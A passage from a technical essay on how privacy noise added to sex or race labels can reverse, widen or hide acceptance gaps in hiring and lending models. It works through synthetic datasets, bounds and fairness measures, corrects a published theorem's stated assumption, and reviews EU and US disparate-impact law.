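The mathematics is the same as for noised labels. A group's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates in the subgroups, and the weights can differ between groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an association cannot reverse when the variable defining the subgroups is unrelated to group membership, because the groups then have the same weights. Makhlouf and Arcolezi's theorem for independent features relies on the same fact.

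However, Simpson's paradox concerns a single set of decisions, while a reversal through noise compares the decisions of two models. The baseline model in S3 favors men at profile 1, treats the sexes alike at the other profiles and favors men overall, so it shows no paradox. Noise creates a case of Yule's paradox by removing the unequal treatment at profile 1. The noise-trained model treats men and women alike at every profile, but its overall acceptance rate is 34 percentage points higher for women.

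Makhlouf and Arcolezi's dataset S4 has Yule's paradox from the start. In a population of 1,000 applicants, it looks like this:

| Profile | Men hired | Women hired | Surplus, men | Surplus, women | Both models accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 160 | −0.03 | −0.10 | neither |
| 1 | 400 of 470 | 340 of 340 | +0.33 | +0.34 | both |

The baseline model accepts 94% of men and 68% of women, a gap of +0.26 that comes entirely from the groups' profiles. At each profile, both surpluses have the same sign, so randomising the sex column cannot change any decision, and the gap stays at +0.26 for every ε. The experimental results agreed down to ε = 0.1, the strongest noise tested.

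The hiring records in S4 also contain an association reversal that does not appear in the model's decisions. The firm hired women at a higher rate than men at both profiles, but hired 80% of men and 74% of women overall. The majority rule removes the differences within profiles because men's and women's hiring rates at each profile are on the same side of 50%.

If the baseline model's decisions show an association reversal, noise can make the overall gap worse. Suppose the model accepts men but not women at some profiles, and never the reverse, but women have a higher overall acceptance rate because they have better profiles. The gap is already negative, and under the theorem for proxies, noise can only leave it unchanged or lower it further. Noise may therefore widen the women's lead, but it cannot put men ahead.

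### Conditions for a reversal

The following conditions apply to two groups, randomised response and a model that follows the majority rule with many records at each profile. They also assume uniform discrimination; without it, a reversal may not need a proxy at all. A gap in men's favor reverses if the data and the noise meet all of them:

- **Unequal treatment.** The baseline model accepts only men at one or more profiles.
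- **Enough noise.** At some of these profiles, e^ε is below the ratio of the larger surplus to the smaller, ignoring signs.
- **A proxy that favors women.** Under the noise-trained model, a larger share of women than of men must have profiles at which the model accepts them. If the noise has closed every conditional gap, this means that women have the accepted profiles more often than men.
- **A large enough change.** The share of women who gain acceptance plus the share of men who lose it must exceed the baseline gap.

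A firm that still holds the true labels can check these conditions without trying every noise level. Under uniform discrimination, adding noise can only move the gap towards the gap of a model trained without the protected attribute. The firm can therefore delete the sex column, retrain the model and compare the acceptance rates of men and women. If men still have the higher rate or the rates are equal, no amount of noise will reverse the gap. If women have the higher rate, some positive ε will reverse it, unless the result depends on a profile where the two surpluses cancel exactly.

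## How large the gap can become

In dataset S3, noise turned a 40-point lead for men into a 34-point lead for women. Makhlouf and Arcolezi built another synthetic dataset, S5, in which the reversed gap is larger than the original. The table shows S5's published proportions, again scaled to 500 men and 500 women.

| Profile | Men hired | Women hired | Surplus, men | Surplus, women | Baseline model accepts | Model trained with ε below 0.34 accepts |
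|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 of 270 | 0 of 30 | −0.21 | −0.03 | neither | neither |
| 1 | 170 of 200 | 170 of 440 | +0.14 | −0.10 | men only | both |
| 2 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | +0.03 | +0.03 | both | both |

The records are the same as in S3, except that 70 rejected women now have profile 1 instead of profile 0. The baseline model still accepts 46% of men and 6% of women, a gap of +0.40.

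With those 70 women, the reversal takes more noise to trigger but is larger. They lower the women's surplus at profile 1 from −0.03 to −0.10, so the decision there changes only when ε falls to about 0.34, compared with 1.54 in S3. At ε = 1, the gap has reversed in S3 but hasn't changed in S5. Once the model accepts women with profile 1, 440 of them gain acceptance instead of 370. Women's acceptance rate rises from 6% to 94%, and the gap becomes 0.46 − 0.94 = −0.48.

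In Makhlouf and Arcolezi's experiment, the gap averaged 0.39 before noise and 0.46 in the other direction afterward. The 0.46 is slightly below 0.48, probably because the women's surplus at profile 1 happened to stay below zero in a few runs.

The share of all applicants the model accepts rises from 26% to 70%, while the firm itself hired 43%. The model's accuracy, measured against the firm's decisions, falls from 77% to 67%. Accuracy fell by only 3 points in S3, so a firm would be more likely to notice a problem in S5.

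### A limit set by the proxies

A limit on how far the gap can move past zero follows in a few steps from Makhlouf and Arcolezi's assumptions, although their theorem for data with proxies doesn't include one.

Suppose uniform discrimination favors men. At each profile, the noise-trained model then accepts both groups, neither group or only men. A profile where it accepts only men adds w₁(x) to the gap, which can only help men. Any lead for women must therefore come from profiles where the model accepts both groups, each of which adds w₁(x) − w₀(x). The lead is largest when these are exactly the profiles that are more common among women. Hence

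noise-trained gap ≥ −TV, where TV = Σ max(w₀(x) − w₁(x), 0).

TV is the total variation distance between the two groups' profile distributions. *FairSHAP* (2025), a paper on editing training data to make classifiers fairer, defines it as the largest difference, across all sets of profiles, between the shares of the two groups that fall in each set. The paper also states that a rule based only on profiles cannot produce a gap larger than TV.

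| Dataset | Baseline gap | Total variation distance | Noise-trained gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | +0.40 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| S5 | +0.40 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| Constructed example where men lose acceptance | +0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

S3 and S5 both reach the limit. The constructed example from the previous section doesn't reach it, because its noise-trained model rejects everyone with profile 1, a profile more common among women.

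The reversed gap can therefore be larger than the original gap only if the total variation distance is also larger than the original gap. In S3 the distance is 0.34, so if each group kept the same profiles, no change to the hiring decisions could turn a gap of +0.40 into a larger one against men.

When the groups are equally large, the distance also determines how accurately someone could guess a person's sex from their profile. The best possible guess is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, which is 67% in S3 and 74% in S5. A firm that holds the true labels can estimate the distance by training a classifier to predict sex from the other features, though an imperfect classifier will underestimate it. With dozens of features, the prediction may be nearly perfect, in which case the limit is close to 1 and rules out very little.

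A small baseline gap can reverse into a much larger one. Suppose 50 of 500 men and 450 of 500 women have profile 1, and the firm hired all 50 of these men, 215 of these women and nobody else. The baseline model accepts only the 50 men, a gap of +0.10. At profile 1 the men's surplus is 50 records and the women's is −20, so with ε below ln 2.5, or about 0.92, the model also accepts all 450 women. The gap becomes −0.80, eight times its original size, while accuracy falls only from 78.5% to 76.5%. The baseline gap is arguably stranger than the reversed one, since the firm hired 43% of women and 10% of men.

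The limit depends on uniform discrimination. In the previous section's example, the data had no proxy and the distance was zero, yet the gap went from +0.20 to −0.40. For such cases, *FairSHAP* proves a more general bound, which is the distance plus the average amount a person's prediction would change if only their group changed. In the example, 40% of each group shared a profile at which the noise-trained model accepted only women, so the bound is 0 + 0.40, which equals the size of the gap.

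### Growth without a change of sides

Noise can also widen a lead women already hold. In this constructed example, the firm hired everyone with profile 2 and nobody with profile 0. Among people with profile 1, it hired 80 of 100 men and 60 of 150 women.

| Profile | Share of men | Share of women | Baseline model accepts | Model trained with ε below 0.69 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | neither | neither |
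| 1 | 20% | 30% | men only | both |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | both | both |

The baseline model accepts 40% of men and 50% of women, a gap of −0.10. With enough noise, it accepts 80% of women and still 40% of men, so the gap becomes −0.40. Men are still the disadvantaged group, but the gap is four times as large, which a check for a change of sign alone would miss.

The starting gap can even be zero. Suppose 30% of men have profile 1 and 50% have profile 0, with everything else as in the table. The baseline model then accepts half of each group. An auditor who looked only at acceptance rates would find nothing wrong, although at profile 1 the model accepts every man and rejects every woman. This unequal treatment offsets the women's better profiles. When noise removes the unequal treatment, the gap goes from zero to −0.30. Makhlouf and colleagues also saw noise widen the gap in an experiment where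 the baseline model was close to fair.

In one experiment on real data, the gap may have reversed and become larger than the original. *FairSHAP* compares models trained with and without the protected attribute, and leaving it out should have the same effect as noise at ε = 0. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, removing race raised the absolute acceptance gap from 0.14 to 0.21. Because these values are absolute, the gap may instead have grown in the same direction. Removing sex from COMPAS reduced the gap between men and women from 0.15 to 0.11, and on the Adult data, removing either attribute changed the corresponding gap by less than 0.01.

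### Which group benefits

Makhlouf and Arcolezi conclude that enough noise benefits the "unprivileged" group more than the "privileged" one, which they define as the group that receives favorable predictions more often. Men are the unprivileged group in the table above by that definition, but noise makes their position much worse. So the conclusion doesn't hold in general, even under uniform discrimination.

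Their theorem does support the claim that noise can only move the gap in favor of the group with the lower hiring rate within profiles. In S3 and S5, that group is women, who have the lower rate at profile 1 and also the lower overall acceptance rate. In other cases, the group with the lower rate within profiles can have the higher overall acceptance rate. When the baseline gap is zero, neither group is privileged, and the conclusion can't be used to predict which group will gain.

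A group doesn't always benefit when more of its members are accepted. If S5 recorded loans instead of jobs, and a positive outcome meant repayment, 270 of the 440 women who gain acceptance would have a record of default.

### When the number of places is fixed

The jump in S5 requires a firm that can accept 700 applicants where it previously accepted 260, which a university with a fixed intake can't do. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) studies a selection rule that such a university could use, which ranks applicants by score and admits a fixed share from the top.

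Suppose the firm has 260 places for the applicants in S5. It ranks them by the past hiring rate for their group and profile and breaks ties at random. With true labels, the 60 people with profile 2 come first, and the 200 men with profile 1 fill the remaining places. The acceptance rates are again 46% for men and 6% for women.

At ε = 0 the model can't distinguish men from women, so the 640 people with profile 1 all have the same estimated hiring rate, 53%, and draw lots for 200 places. On average, 62.5 men and 137.5 women win one. Adding the 30 men and 30 women with profile 2 gives acceptance rates of 18.5% for men and 33.5% for women. Women gain only the places that men lose. The gap still reverses, from +0.40 to −0.15, but the result is much closer to zero than −0.48.

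However, this happens only when the labels are completely random. At any positive ε, applicants labeled "man" still have a higher hiring rate at profile 1 than applicants labeled "woman", so the 200 men still rank ahead of the 440 women. In a finite dataset, chance could alter the order when ε is close to zero. Otherwise, ranking for a fixed number of places prevents the reversal in S5.

It doesn't protect every dataset, because noise can change the order of people with different profiles. The constructed example below has 300 places, and the firm hired nobody with the profile shared by another 300 men and 100 women.

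| Group | Hired | Hiring rate, true labels | Hiring rate, labels noised at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, profile 1 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 79% |
| Men, profile 2 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 39% |
| Women, profile 1 | 100 of 200 | 50% | 58% |
| Women, profile 2 | 20 of 200 | 10% | 18% |

With true labels, the firm accepts all 200 men in the table and fills the other 100 places by lot from the women with profile 1. It accepts 40% of all men and 20% of all women. Once ε is below about 2.4, where only about 8% of labels are false, the women with profile 1 rank above the men with profile 2 and take their places. The firm then accepts 20% of men and 40% of women. The total variation limit applies to rankings too, since men still rank no lower than women with the same profile.

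Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a selection by its efficiency (the average qualification of those admitted) and its equity (the disadvantaged group's share of places). They prove that when a ranking is simplified by giving everyone in a broad category that category's average score, adding group membership raises efficiency and lowers equity. Full noise has the opposite effect in S5, where women's share of the 260 places rises from 12% to 64% and the share of accepted applicants whom the firm had actually hired falls from 88% to 64%.

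The proof assumes that group membership makes no difference to anyone's true qualifications. Group membership helps with prediction only because the simplified ranking leaves out information. In the paper's example, a college stops reading admission essays. If fewer disadvantaged students write strong essays because their schools have less money, a student's background helps predict how strong the unread essay is.

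### Linear scores

Many lenders and employers use scores that give each feature a single weight, which the majority rule describes poorly. Consider a score fitted by ordinary least squares to the protected attribute A and one other feature X:

score = c + βA + γX.

β is the direct effect of membership. If d is the difference between the groups' average values of X, group 1 minus group 0, then the groups' average scores differ by β + γd.

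At ε = 0 the noised label contains no information about group membership A, so with plenty of data its weight is zero and X picks up part of A's effect. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the standard formula for this omitted-variable bias: the weight on X changes by β·Cov(X, A)/Var(X). In her fictitious example, salaries rise by 100 for each year of education, and immigrants earn 500 less than natives with the same education. A regression without ethnicity gives an estimate of 128 per year of education, because immigrants in the data have less education and low education partly stands in for being an immigrant.

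The new gap is the new weight multiplied by d. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) expresses the group gap of a linear predictor as its covariance with membership divided by the product of the two groups' shares. Applied to X, this gives d = Cov(X, A)/Var(A), because the variance of a two-valued attribute is the product of the shares. Combining the two formulas, a step that neither paper takes, gives

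full-noise gap = d·(γ + β·Cov(X, A)/Var(X)) = βρ² + γd,

where ρ² is the squared correlation between A and X. Noise leaves the effect through the feature, γd, as it was and reduces the direct effect from β to βρ². In Žliobaitė's data, natives earn 760 more than immigrants on average, of which 500 is the direct effect and 260 comes from education. With ρ² of about 0.146, the full-noise gap is 73 + 260 = 333. It doesn't reverse because both effects favor natives.

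If the effects oppose each other, the gap can reverse. When β = 0.20, γd = −0.10 and ρ² = 0.25, the baseline gap is +0.10 and the full-noise gap is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. In general, a gap in favor of group 1 reverses when γd lies between −β and −βρ². The reversed gap can also be larger than the original. If γd is −0.15 instead, the gap goes from +0.05 to −0.10, so the growth in S5 is not due only to the majority rule.

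For a given γd, a stronger correlation between the feature and the group makes reversal harder here. A feature that reveals membership exactly has ρ² = 1 and accounts for the whole direct effect, so noise changes nothing. Under the majority rule, however, a stronger correlation raises the limit on the reversed gap.

The gap also changes gradually as ε falls. For two equally large groups in the example with γd = −0.10, solving the regression with noised labels gives an average score gap of +0.015 at ε = 1, zero at about ε = 0.74, and −0.015 at ε = 0.5. Between the extremes, the weight on the label reflects a mixture of both groups. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) similarly finds that when regressions use race guessed from other data, each coefficient becomes a weighted mixture of the true group effects.

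These are all differences in average scores. Acceptance rates also depend on the cutoff and on how each group's scores spread around the average, so the gap in acceptance rates may reverse at a different ε or not at all.

### Where the direct effect comes from

A positive β may reflect prejudice in past decisions, but it can also arise when the other features are inaccurate. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) study the reverse of randomised response, adding noise to the features and leaving the group label accurate. In their model, the outcome depends only on a person's true features, and the noise is equally strong for everyone. Even so, a linear regression that includes the group label gives it some weight if the groups' average features differ, and the weight grows with the noise. Omitting a feature is equivalent to adding infinite noise to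 it.

In one of the paper's examples, a regression predicts a value from a noisy measurement of it, and the true values average 1 in one group and 4 in the other. Without the group label, the regression underestimates the higher group by 0.55 on average and overestimates the lower one by 0.27. With the label, the average error in each group is zero, but by the paper's formula, the predictions for two people with the same true value but in different groups differ by an expected 1.8.

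Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets, on crime rates, law students and secondary-school students. The weight on group membership rose with the noise where the groups had different averages. It didn't rise in the law school data for men and women, whose averages were almost the same.

If a single noisy feature is the only source of the direct effect, noise on the group label can't reverse the score gap. The feature and the regression's weight on membership both favor the group with the better average, so β and γd have the same sign. In the two-group example, the gap in average predictions is 3 with true labels (1.8 from membership and 1.2 from the measurement) and about 2.2 at ε = 0.

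With several features, the effects can oppose each other. Suppose men are on average better at something the firm measures badly, and women are better at something it measures well. Membership then counts in men's favor, while the accurately measured feature counts in women's. This combination allows a reversal, and it can arise without anyone being prejudiced.

In practice the direct effect may be modest. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender, estimates that letting the risk model use race and gender would lower approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and raise them by 1.5 points for women. Full noise on the group labels of such a model should undo those changes, shifting approval rates by a few points. In S5, by comparison, women's acceptance rises by 88 points.

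## How the answer depends on the fairness definition

In S5, adding noise makes the model accept the 440 women with profile 1, whom it otherwise rejects. Its other decisions, including all those about men, stay the same. The table shows how this change affects the standard fairness measures, using the firm's own hiring decisions as the true outcomes. Each gap is the men's figure minus the women's.

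| Measure | Men, before and after | Women, before | Women, after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.94 | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| True positive rate | 0.87 | 0.15 | 1.00 | +0.72 | −0.13 |
| False positive rate | 0.11 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.11 | −0.79 |
| Precision | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.43 | −0.13 | +0.44 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.46 | +0.22 | +0.42 |
| Acceptance rate at profile 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

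The true positive rate is the share of applicants hired by the firm whom the model accepts, and the difference in this rate between groups is the equal-opportunity gap. The false positive rate is the share of applicants rejected by the firm whom the model accepts. Precision is the share of applicants accepted by the model whom the firm hired, and accuracy is the share of the model's decisions that match the firm's.

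The acceptance gap reverses and grows. The equal-opportunity gap also reverses, but it shrinks from 0.72 to 0.13. The accuracy gap nearly doubles but keeps the same direction, and the conditional gap at profile 1 disappears. A firm that picked its measure after seeing these results could report that the gap reversed, shrank, grew or disappeared.

High precision is not obviously good for the group that has it. Before the noise, the model accepted only women with a perfect hiring record, which suggests it held women to a stricter standard. After the noise, men had the higher precision. The precision row has the opposite signs from the acceptance gap row, but both can be read as a disadvantage moving from women to men.

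### Why the measures diverge

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, give an identity that connects three of the rows. If π₁ and π₀ are the shares of men and women with a positive true outcome, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then

acceptance gap = π₁ · (TPR gap) + (1 − π₁) · (FPR gap) + (π₁ − π₀) · (TPR₀ − FPR₀).

In S5, π₁ is 0.46 and π₀ is 0.40. The three terms are 0.33, 0.06 and 0.01 before the noise, and −0.06, −0.43 and 0.01 after it. The original gap came mostly from women the firm had hired but the model rejected. Almost nine tenths of the reversed gap comes from women the firm had turned down but the model now accepts. The equal-opportunity gap excludes those women, which is why it is much smaller.

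S5 differs from S3 only in the profile of 70 rejected women, so for the same reason the equal-opportunity gap goes from +0.72 to −0.13 in both datasets.

Equalised odds is a stricter standard that requires both the true and the false positive rates to match across groups. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh measure departures from it as either the larger of the two absolute gaps or their average. Noise makes S5 slightly worse on both measures, raising the larger gap from 0.72 to 0.79 and the average from 0.42 to 0.46. It makes S3 better, lowering the larger gap from 0.72 to 0.56 and the average from 0.42 to 0.34. Because both measures use absolute values, neither shows that both underlying gaps have changed sign.

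Whether the noise widened the gap between men and women also depends on how the gap is measured. The difference between their acceptance rates grew, but the ratio became less extreme, since women's rate was 13% of men's before the noise and men's was 49% of women's afterward. The ratio of refusal rates became more extreme, because women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be refused before the noise and men were nine times as likely as women afterward.

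Makhlouf and Arcolezi leave accuracy to future work, but the majority rule implies that noise cannot raise either group's accuracy on the training data, because the baseline model already makes the decision that matches most records for each group and profile. Whichever group's decisions change loses accuracy (or keeps it, in a tie), even if the changes are new acceptances. In S5, that group is women. In the earlier constructed example where men lose acceptance, men's accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.76 while women's stays at 0.82, so the accuracy gap reverses.

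The equal-opportunity gap can also reverse when the acceptance gap does not. Rivas and Frank trained models on the Adult data to predict high incomes, without sex as an input, and capped the difference between men's and women's average scores. All the models learned from examples altered to mislead them, with and without the cap. On unaltered test data, a moderate cap produced these average gaps, in percentage points:

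| Model | Acceptance gap, no cap | Acceptance gap, capped | Equal-opportunity gap, no cap | Equal-opportunity gap, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +18.5 | +9.1 | +17.3 | −3.0 |
| Small neural network | +18.3 | +10.0 | +8.7 | −8.7 |

Men still had the higher acceptance rate, but women with high incomes were now more likely to be classified correctly than men with high incomes. Each average covers only three runs, and the logistic result of −3.0 is smaller than the variation between runs. With the tightest cap and altered test inputs, the gaps reached about −20 and −22.5. The cap, not privacy noise, caused these reversals, but the identity applies to any change in a model's decisions. Rivas and Frank also prove that an acceptance gap of exactly zero is compatible with any equal-opportunity gap from −1 to 1.

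### The equal-opportunity theorem and its assumption

Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove a theorem that places the noise-trained model's equal-opportunity gap between the baseline gap and zero, inclusive, whether or not the data contain a proxy. This seems to rule out the reversal in S5. They explain the reversals in S3 and S5 by noting, correctly, that neither dataset satisfies the theorem's assumption, but their proof uses a different assumption from the one they state.

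The printed assumption, called "Reliable Y", requires men and women with the same profile to have the same rate of positive outcomes. Equal rates give the two surpluses the same sign at every profile, so under the majority rule the equal-opportunity gap is the same at every ε. Read this way, the theorem is correct but trivial, because its assumption excludes every dataset in which noise changes that gap.

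The proof instead relies on a condition about people with a positive outcome, here called qualified:

P[X = x | Y = 1, A = 1] = P[X = x | Y = 1, A = 0] for every profile x.

In words, qualified men and qualified women have the same distribution of profiles. Each profile then has the same weight in both groups' true positive rates, so the equal-opportunity gap is a weighted average of the conditional gaps. Since noise can only close conditional gaps, the argument for independent features also applies here, with qualified applicants in place of all applicants. It again holds only if discrimination is uniform, or at least if the baseline model never favors men at one profile and women at another.

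Makhlouf and Arcolezi justify this step by citing the printed assumption, but the assumption does not imply the step. Suppose 80% of experienced and 20% of inexperienced applicants are suited to a job, regardless of sex, and that 70 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have experience. The printed assumption holds, but 90% of the suited men have experience, compared with 63% of the suited women, so the condition in the proof fails. A model that accepts all experienced applicants and no others has an equal-opportunity gap of +0.27, with or without noise.

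The paper's appendix presents Dataset S7 as satisfying the assumption, so the dataset shows which condition its creators meant. The table scales the dataset's proportions to 1,000 applicants.

| Profile | Men hired | Women hired | Baseline model accepts | ε between 0.22 and 0.34 | ε below 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 140 | men only | men only | both |
| 1 | 70 of 130 | 70 of 110 | both | both | both |
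| 2 | 40 of 90 | 40 of 100 | neither | neither | neither |
| 3 | 60 of 80 | 60 of 80 | both | both | both |
| 4 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 170 | men only | neither | neither |

The firm hired equal numbers of men and women at every profile, so the condition in the proof holds exactly. The printed assumption fails at every profile except 3. At profile 0, for instance, the firm hired all the men and 36% of the women.

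The equal-opportunity gap changes as the theorem predicts. The baseline model accepts 85% of the hired men and 48% of the hired women, a gap of +0.37. When ε is just below 0.34, the model stops accepting men with profile 4, and the gap falls to +0.19. When ε is below 0.22, the model also accepts women with profile 0, and the gap reaches zero. S7 also violates uniform discrimination, since women have the higher hiring rate at profile 1. The result still holds because the baseline model accepts both groups at that profile.

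The mistake appears in the May 2024 preprint but not in Makhlouf's slides from November 2023, which still list equal opportunity as future work. The French repository HAL gives the paper's publication details from a July 2024 conference but attaches the same uncorrected first version of the preprint. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh don't mention a correction in their 2025 summary of the paper. The IEEE's typeset version may differ. The mistake is simple to fix by replacing the printed assumption with the condition on qualified people and stating that the result requires uniform discrimination.

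### Why S3 and S5 escape the theorem

S3 and S5 violate the repaired condition only slightly. Of the 230 men the firm hired, 30 had profile 0, while none of the 200 women it hired did. The noise-trained model rejects everyone with profile 0 and accepts everyone else, so it rejects those 30 men (13% of the hired men) and none of the hired women, which accounts for the whole reversed gap of −0.13.

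They also explain why the equal-opportunity gap shrinks while the acceptance gap grows. By the same reasoning as for acceptance rates, the reversed equal-opportunity gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between the profiles of qualified men and qualified women. In S5 that distance is 0.13, compared with 0.48 for all applicants, so no amount of noise the firm added could have produced a large equal-opportunity gap against men in this dataset.

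The condition is hard to meet in practice. It fails if qualified women have career breaks more often than qualified men, or if qualified applicants from poorer families more often attended less selective schools. Makhlouf and Arcolezi's proportions for US law graduates imply that about three quarters of the Black candidates who passed the bar exam had low undergraduate grades, compared with about half of the others. The proportions are too coarsely rounded to give exact figures, but the difference is large. The theorem gives no guarantee when such differences exist.

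### Whether the reversed gap is discrimination

After noise is added to group membership, the model in S5 accepts 94% of women and 46% of men, but changing an applicant's sex would not change the decision for any applicant. People disagree about whether this is unfair to men.

Those who compare people with equal profiles would say the gap between the groups is not unfair, since by the standard of Žliobaitė and colleagues the groups' different profiles explain all of it. A woman with profile 1 could fairly object to losing a job because many other women are also well prepared for it.

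People who judge fairness by group outcomes reply that a profile contains only what the firm chose to record. A lender that refuses everyone from a mostly Black postcode treats equal profiles equally, and so does an employer whose profiles omit whatever men tend to be good at. Equal treatment of profiles is therefore too easy a test to pass. In S5, the firm hired 30 men with profile 0, presumably for something the profile leaves out. The firm judged these men as suitable as the women it hired, but the model rejects all 30 men and none of those women.

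The dispute also depends on whether the recorded outcomes can be trusted. At profile 1, the firm hired 85% of men and 39% of women. If that difference reflects real ability, the model trained with noise accepts 270 unsuited women, and its accuracy for women falls from 0.66 to 0.46.

Suppose instead that the firm was prejudiced and that women with profile 1 were as suited as the men, with everything else as recorded. Then 374 of these 440 women were suited. The baseline model's accuracy for women is only 0.25, and noise raises it to 0.87, almost the same as for men. Women's precision becomes 0.86 instead of 0.43. Overall, 81% of the women and 46% of the men were suited to the job, and most of the gap of −0.48 reflects this difference. Both interpretations fit the dataset, so a firm needs evidence from outside its hiring records, such as later job performance, to choose between them.

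### Direct and indirect discrimination in law

EU law draws a similar distinction. Directive 2006/54/EC, which covers sex discrimination in employment, defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of their sex than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination is using an apparently neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Directive 2000/43/EC applies the same two concepts to race and ethnic origin.

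The baseline model in S5 looks like direct discrimination, since at profile 1 it accepts men and rejects women because of their sex. The noise-trained model still receives each applicant's sex, but its decisions don't depend on it, so men would have to argue indirect discrimination. The employer would then have to justify using the profile. It could point out that it had hired 53% of applicants with profile 1 and 10% of those with profile 0, but this shows that the profile predicts the employer's past hiring decisions, which is weaker evidence than showing that it predicts job performance.

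US law calls the two concepts disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the second is in dispute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional procedure. Applicants first show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can respond that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the applicants must then show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

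The third step would be awkward for men in S5. Training on true labels would reduce the gap from 0.48 to 0.40, but only by rejecting women who match accepted men, which is disparate treatment. A more detailed profile that identified the 30 suitable men with profile 0 would be better.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, the office objected that the guidelines create liability regardless of an employer's likely intent and turn a guarantee of equal treatment into one of equal outcomes. The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. Its opinion guides federal agencies but does not repeal the statute or bind the courts. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports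 that the agency responsible for the guidelines has since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them.

For credit, the change has already happened. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate, and its implementing regulation had included an "effects test" since 1977 (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21. The rule's official summary, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to overturn the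 rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and the CFPB's rule does not change state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026).

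A US mortgage lender could therefore face a federal claim over a reversed acceptance gap even without unequal treatment. If courts uphold the new credit rule, the same gap in a credit card company's decisions would not violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but it might still violate state law.

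## More than two groups and unequal noise

Makhlouf and Arcolezi's theorems assume two groups whose labels are equally likely to be false. Race, nationality and age band usually have more than two values, and a firm can add more noise to one group's labels than to another's. With three groups, noise can reverse a gap between two of them even if the data contain no proxy. With unequal noise, the gap in dataset S3 can reverse at any ε, however large.

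### Generalised randomised response

For k groups, the standard procedure is generalised randomised response. It reports the true group with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and each of the other groups with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). With k = 2 this is randomised response, and for any k it uses the whole privacy allowance.

For a given ε, labels become less accurate as the number of groups grows. At ε = 1, a label has a 73% chance of being correct with two groups, 58% with three, and 35% with six. Osoba and colleagues apply the procedure to six race and ethnicity categories at LinkedIn. Even with six groups, the true group is still the most likely label, because each of the other five has only a 13% chance.

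With many groups and strict privacy, other procedures estimate group sizes better than generalised randomised response. In *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016), Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage compare ways of estimating group sizes from noised labels. They find that the error of generalised randomised response shrinks at the best possible rate when ε is large but not when it is small. One alternative, subset selection, has each person report a set of groups instead of one. With six groups and ε = 1, each person reports two groups, and the true one is among them 58% of the time.

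### Why small groups are pulled hardest

Under generalised randomised response, everyone has a base probability of 1/(e^ε + k − 1) of receiving label a, whatever their group. Members of group a have an additional probability of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + k − 1) of receiving it. The records labeled a are therefore a mixture of a random sample of the whole population and some extra members of group a. If sₐ is the group's share of the population, the sizes of these two parts are in the ratio 1 to (e^ε − 1)sₐ.

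The random sample has the overall positive rate r, and the extra members have the group's own rate rₐ. The positive rate among records labeled a is therefore

r'ₐ = (1 − Wₐ)·r + Wₐ·rₐ, where Wₐ = (e^ε − 1)sₐ / (1 + (e^ε − 1)sₐ).

The number of groups cancels out, so how far a group's rate moves depends only on ε and the group's share of the population. At ε = 1, a group's own rate keeps a weight of 46% if the group makes up half the population, but only 8% if it makes up 5%. The same formula applies within a single profile, using the shares and rates among people with that profile.

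Every noised rate therefore lies between the lowest and highest true rates, so the widest gap between any two groups in the data cannot grow, as Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove. Their result doesn't cover whether noise can change the order of the groups.

### How two groups swap places

Suppose three groups apply to a firm and all the applicants have the same profile. The overall hiring rate is 0.46.

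| Group | Share of applicants | Hired, true labels | Weight on own rate at ε = 1 | Hired, noised labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.90 | 8% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.70 | 44% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.20 | 46% | 0.34 |

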